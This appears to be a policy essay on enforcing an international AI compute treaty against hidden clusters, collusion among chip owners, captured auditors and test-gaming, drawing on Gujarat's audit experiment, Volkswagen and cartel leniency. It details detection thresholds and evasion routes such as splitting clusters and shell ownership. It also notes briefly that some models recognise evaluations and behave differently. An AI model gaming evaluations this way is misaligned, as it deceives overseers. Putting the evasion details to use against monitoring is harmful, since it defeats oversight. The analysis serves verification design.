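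Cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a large data centre. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, which is roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, the cooling equipment looks more like that of an ordinary commercial building. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it.

The table combines these findings with the chip speed that MIRI assumes.

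| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of detection from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 days | Good, and concealment is difficult |
| 10,000 | 117 days | Good, unless somebody is deliberately hiding it |
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | Poor |
| 100 | 32 years | Very poor |

Public sources also don't show who owns many AI chips or where they are. Epoch AI has traced 78% of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners but has located the data centres that hold only 15% of them, or about 3 million. Of the 4.5 million chips it has not traced to an owner, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

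Nobody has shown that such a cluster exists, and the 15% figure understates how well detection can work, because Epoch AI searched only for large sites and used public information. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10 MW figure rests on a single study and that they did not investigate concealment in depth. They also did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, so their analysis does not settle the problem of a government helping to hide the chips.

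A government colluding with its own firms could withhold some of the best evidence. Other governments need the power company's cooperation to get electricity records, and they need permission to fly surveillance aircraft in the country's airspace. They could still use satellites, which need neither, but they would lose much of their ability to find medium-sized sites, where satellites are weakest.

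Power records would be of limited use for small sites even with full cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could plausibly check all the larger ones, but they could hardly check all the smaller ones, whose electricity use resembles that of many ordinary businesses.

Whether collusion defeats an agreement depends on the agreement's limit on training compute. On MIRI's assumptions, 10,000 hidden H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Spies, defectors or suspicious neighbours would have time to notice. The same chips would exceed MIRI's own limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in just over a day. A higher limit is therefore much easier to enforce against a dishonest government, but models trained below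 it would become more dangerous each year as training methods became more efficient.

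## Collusion among firms, and between firms and inspectors

Even a government that wants to enforce an AI agreement has to deal with companies that help one another cheat and inspectors who help the companies. In the simplest case, several chip owners act together while each stays under a threshold.

### Counting chips that belong to different owners

Suppose a law applied the 16-chip threshold in MIRI's draft to each owner separately. The table shows how long a group would need to reach the draft's prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP if every member owned 16 chips and the group could use them together efficiently.

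| Owners acting together | Total chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Owners who would have to register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 years | None |
| 10 | 160 | 73 days | None |
| 100 | 1,600 | 7 days | None |

The draft avoids this problem because its three tests for a cluster (a shared site, fast links or a shared task) don't depend on who owns the chips. Scher and colleagues give the example of three eight-chip servers in one building. Together they have 24 chips, so the government would have to register them even if they belonged to three different companies. The threshold for fast links is 25 gigabits a second because ordinary internet connections outside data centres are slower than that.

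The shared-site test will also catch innocent owners. Three start-ups on different floors of an office block could jointly have a covered cluster, and the draft doesn't say which of them should report it. A national law could give the duty to report to whoever runs the building, and exempt tenants who show that their machines do unrelated work. The shared-task test will matter more as developers learn to train over slower connections, but it is the hardest to apply, because inspectors have to find out what the chips were doing.

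The draft also bars governments from breaking up chip clusters, or hiding or reassigning chips, to escape registration, and bars anyone from rotating small stockpiles between sites to defeat monitoring. Because the ban on breaking up clusters binds governments, each would need a law that forbids owners to do the same. American banking law shows what can go wrong with such a law. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split a payment to avoid the report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned a gambler's conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year. A chip law should require proof only that the owner split the cluster to avoid registration, not that the owner knew this was illegal.

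If two companies each do half the training of one model, the law should also add the halves together when it applies limits on training runs. The EU's AI Act already counts the cumulative computation that went into a model.

### Shell companies and friendly witnesses

An owner can also divide its chips among companies it secretly controls. The usual remedy is to register the person who ultimately controls each company. The United States had begun to collect this information about most small companies, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies, so whoever runs a chip register would have to collect it separately.

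A test based on control doesn't cover independent companies that have agreed to cooperate. American securities law offers a better model. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's shares must disclose it, and investors who agree to act together count as one person. An AI law could likewise treat companies that agree to pool their chips as one owner, even if the agreement isn't in writing.

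An AI developer could also collude with its cloud provider. Inspectors could compare the developer's account of a training run with the provider's usage records, but a match is weak evidence if both companies profit from the run. Amazon and Google, for example, rent chips to Anthropic and have invested billions of dollars in it. This doesn't suggest that any of them would lie, but an inspectorate should not treat a provider's word as independent evidence about a developer it partly owns. It should look for confirmation from power meters or network taps.

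Finally, rivals may agree not to report each other. They often know a good deal about each other, because they hire each other's staff and buy from the same suppliers. Companies that expect to compete for years can sustain a promise of silence in the same way as a promise to hold back. Meetings to agree on safety standards would give them an opportunity to make such a promise, which is a good reason to keep the transcript and the government chair that section 708 of the Defense Production Act requires.

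### The auditors of Gujarat

Companies can also collude with the people who check them. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, and the state had anticipated this conflict of interest. An audit firm could serve a plant for only three years in a row, its teams needed recertification every two years, and the regulator could strike off a firm for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to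 carry out, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers chose the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
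4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the engineers also took unannounced readings at a sample of plants under the old system. About 56% of their readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85%. Many of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut this 29-point gap by about 80%.

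The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. This is strong evidence that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without repeat readings would leave room for bribes, and repeat readings would do little if plants could still hire the most lenient firm.

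An AI developer could offer an auditor far more than a textile plant could, including a well-paid job, so an AI scheme would also need a waiting period before auditors could work for companies they had audited. A bigger difficulty is that accuracy pay depends on someone being able to repeat the auditor's measurement. A second team could rerun part of a declared training run and compare the results, but it would have more trouble settling whether a company's safeguards are "adequate", since two honest experts might disagree. Accuracy pay would suit repeatable checks, but for judgments like adequacy it might just teach auditors to agree with each other.

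### How Volkswagen passed its tests

Volkswagen deceived regulators without corrupting them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), the company's engineers began work on a new diesel engine in 2006 and realised that they could not make it both meet American emissions standards and appeal to customers. They wrote software that recognised the publicly available standard laboratory test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States.

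Outsiders exposed the scheme by testing cars on the road rather than in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, commissioned the tests from West Virginia University, which published the results in March 2014. For about 18 months, Volkswagen gave regulators false technical explanations. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September 2015, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

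An AI developer that knows exactly how inspectors will test a model could prepare it for the test. Some models can also recognise when somebody is evaluating them and behave differently, even if nobody at the company intended it. Inspectors should therefore vary their tests, keep some secret and look at how models behave in ordinary use.

The settlement is also a useful model for auditing. Volkswagen had to accept an independent monitor for at least three years and test its cars on the road with the type of equipment used to catch it. Fortune (2017) reported that the company also had to separate product development from certification and testing, and that the monitor could see company documents, interview employees and report to the Justice Department. AI companies could similarly have one team release a model and another certify it.

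### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities have long dealt with companies that conspire in secret. Since 1993, the first company to confess to its part in an American price-fixing cartel has been able to escape criminal fines, sometimes after an investigation has begun. Only one company in each cartel can benefit.

Suppose firms X and Y have each hidden a forbidden training run and know about each other's. The run is worth 3 to X, the fine is 10, and inspectors have a one in five chance of discovering it on their own. If Y stays silent, keeping quiet is worth 1 to X on average, which is the run's value of 3 minus an expected fine of 2. Confessing is worth 0, because X escapes the fine but has to give up the model. X therefore keeps quiet if it trusts Y completely. But if Y confesses first, X loses the model and pays the fine, so X does better by confessing once it thinks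 there is more than a one in 11 chance that Y will do so.

The same example shows why leniency works better alongside inspections. If an investigation raises the chance of discovery to one half, keeping quiet is worth minus 2 to X, so it should confess even if it trusts Y. Most American leniency applicants, perhaps 80% to 90%, have come forward only after the Justice Department opened an investigation.

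The effect of leniency is hard to measure because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) therefore models how leniency should change the number of discoveries. If leniency exposes existing cartels, discoveries should rise soon after its introduction. If it also deters new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because fewer cartels remain to find. American cases over 20 years were consistent with both effects, which is indirect evidence that leniency works.

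Leniency programmes reduce penalties for companies that confess to taking part in a cartel. Applications to these programmes in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023). Companies may be forming fewer cartels, or they may have become less willing to confess. A company that escapes the government's fine may still face lawsuits from its customers, and confessing in one country can expose it to penalties in another. An AI agreement should therefore let a company confess once, to the inspectorate, and oblige every Party to honour any leniency granted.

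A company granted leniency should never be allowed to keep the forbidden model. Leniency also won't persuade a company to come forward if it expects the model to win it the AI race outright.

### Paying and protecting informants

Rewarding informants may work better than leniency alone. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, participants played companies that could fix prices. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised prices, because participants reported each other to punish cheating on the cartel, even at a cost to themselves. Leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. When informants received rewards, prices fell to the competitive level. The effect may differ in size outside the laboratory, because executives and engineers risk much more than the participants did.

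In the example, a reward of 2 would make X confess even if it trusted Y completely. Paying guilty companies might encourage them to break the rules to collect the reward, so it makes more sense to pay individuals. The US Justice Department's antitrust division started its first programme of this kind in July 2025. Rider (2026), writing in a law firm's newsletter, describes a "frenzy" of tips and counts 100 new investigations in 2025, though the programme can't have caused those that began before July.

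Informants are most useful when many people know the secret. Suppose each insider has a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 78% with 150 insiders and 18% with 20. If rewards doubled each insider's chance to 2%, these figures would rise to 95% and 33%. All of them would be lower if the insiders were loyal colleagues who influenced each other.

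Article X of MIRI's draft contains detailed protections:

- Nobody may dismiss, blacklist, threaten, prosecute or deport an informant, or punish the informant's family.
- Confidentiality agreements are void if they prevent a protected report.
- Governments must offer asylum, travel documents and safe transit.
- Retaliating against an informant, or revealing a protected identity without authority, breaches the agreement itself.

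The draft also promises incentives but sets no amounts. It goes further than the nuclear safeguards system, under which informants depend on their own country's law. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for checking on other countries but only somewhat useful for finding clusters at home, where the police have other tools.

Existing protection for whistleblowers is patchy. Baker and colleagues cite reports that leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids companies to punish staff who report catastrophic risks, but it mainly protects employees whose job is to assess those risks, so a technician who noticed an unregistered room full of chips might not qualify. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen engineers disagreed at an early meeting about the project to cheat on emissions tests, and a manager allowed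 it to continue. With a reward and a safe way to report, someone might have exposed the cheating years before road tests did.

### Comparing sales records with declarations

If governments check declarations against sales records, as MIRI proposes, another company's records could also expose an owner who hides chips.

Suppose Nvidia's records show that it sold 5,000 chips to a cloud provider, and the provider declares 4,700. The provider can document that it resold 150 and has destruction certificates for another 50, which leaves 100 unexplained. That is only 2% of the sale, but 100 H100s could reach MIRI's prohibited level in 117 days. The inspectorate could do this calculation because the draft lets it demand a record of every transfer and requires a certificate for every chip destroyed.

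A 2% gap in records of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted would be about 400,000 chips, too many to ignore. Most of the gap would probably come from clerical errors, as with the mismatched chemical declarations that the OPCW receives, so the records would be most useful for choosing which owners to inspect.

A seller can also collude with a buyer, since both profit from the sale. Inspectors could guard against this by comparing the seller's records with those of its suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging. If the number of chips packaged exceeded the number sold or in stock, inspectors would know that some were missing. A conspiracy to hide them would need accomplices in several companies, probably in more than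 one country. These checks would not find chips that smugglers had already moved.

### Inspectors from rival states

The joint American and Chinese inspections in MIRI's draft would also make bribery harder, because a developer would have to corrupt both countries' inspectors. Under Article IX, both countries would place auditors in selected high-risk organisations too, including some that used to do AI research. As in Gujarat's reformed audits, the company would neither choose nor pay the inspectors.

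Inspections work less well if the inspectors develop a common interest in avoiding trouble. Two inspectors who have shared an office for five years may be reluctant to report a violation that could cause a diplomatic incident, so governments should rotate inspectors and occasionally send a different team to repeat their checks.

### What the 2026 arrangements lack

The auditors and embedded assessors that AI companies accepted in 2026 have better access but much less independence than Gujarat's auditors, who visited each plant for about three days a year. The table compares the announced terms with the safeguards discussed above.

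| Safeguard | White House Accord | Anthropic's and OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider chooses the auditor | No, each company hires its own | No, the company agrees terms with each assessor |
| A common fund pays | No | None announced |
| A second team repeats some checks | No | None announced |
| Leniency for the first to confess | No, and there is no penalty to escape | No, and there is no penalty to escape |
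| Rewards for informants | No | None announced |
| Comparison with sales records | No | None announced |
| Inspectors from a rival state | No | No |

OpenAI's use of four organisations could partly make up for the lack of a second team, but only if the work they have agreed to do overlaps. METR works inside both companies, so it can notice if one calls a precaution impossible when the other already takes it. But METR needs both companies' goodwill to continue.

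The lack of a penalty matters most, because the other safeguards depend on one. Leniency has no value to a company that faces no fine, and the Gujarat plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* suggests that the lessons of cartel enforcement also apply to collusion between auditors and managers. A law that punished false reports could offer immunity to whichever of the two first admitted to one.

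Choosing auditors at random would be difficult while only a handful of organisations can do the work. A government could start by approving a list of auditors, paying them from a levy on developers and appointing each for a fixed term that the company can't end early. The Accord's six signatories could write a fixed term and a second team into their first audit contracts without waiting for Congress.

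### Whether more checks mean more leaks

Companies can reasonably object that each additional auditor, informant or foreign inspector might leak their code. An assessor who moves between competitors could accidentally pass secrets from one to another. Sales records also reveal who a chip maker's customers are and how fast they are expanding.

But several of the safeguards give nobody more access. Changing who picks and pays the auditor doesn't change what the auditor sees, and leniency requires no inspection. Repeat checks expose information to a second team, but in Gujarat they covered only a fifth of readings. Whistleblower channels can go to the inspectorate instead of the press, and Baker and colleagues recommend programmes that are narrow and non-public. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could check samples of sales data without seeing it all.

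Until there are jointly secured clusters that can check a training run without revealing it, secrecy will depend mostly on the inspectors. MIRI's draft would log and restrict their access to training data, and it cites the IAEA, whose staff face criminal penalties for leaks.

The objection is strongest against inspectors from rival states, and the draft makes the problem worse. Under its terms, inspectors must protect companies' secrets, but the inspectorate must share everything with both governments. If inspectors sent an American developer's training code to headquarters, it could therefore reach Beijing legally. The drafters could fix this by keeping code and data where inspectors examine them and sending both governments only the findings. A government that doubted the findings could ask for a new team to repeat the check.
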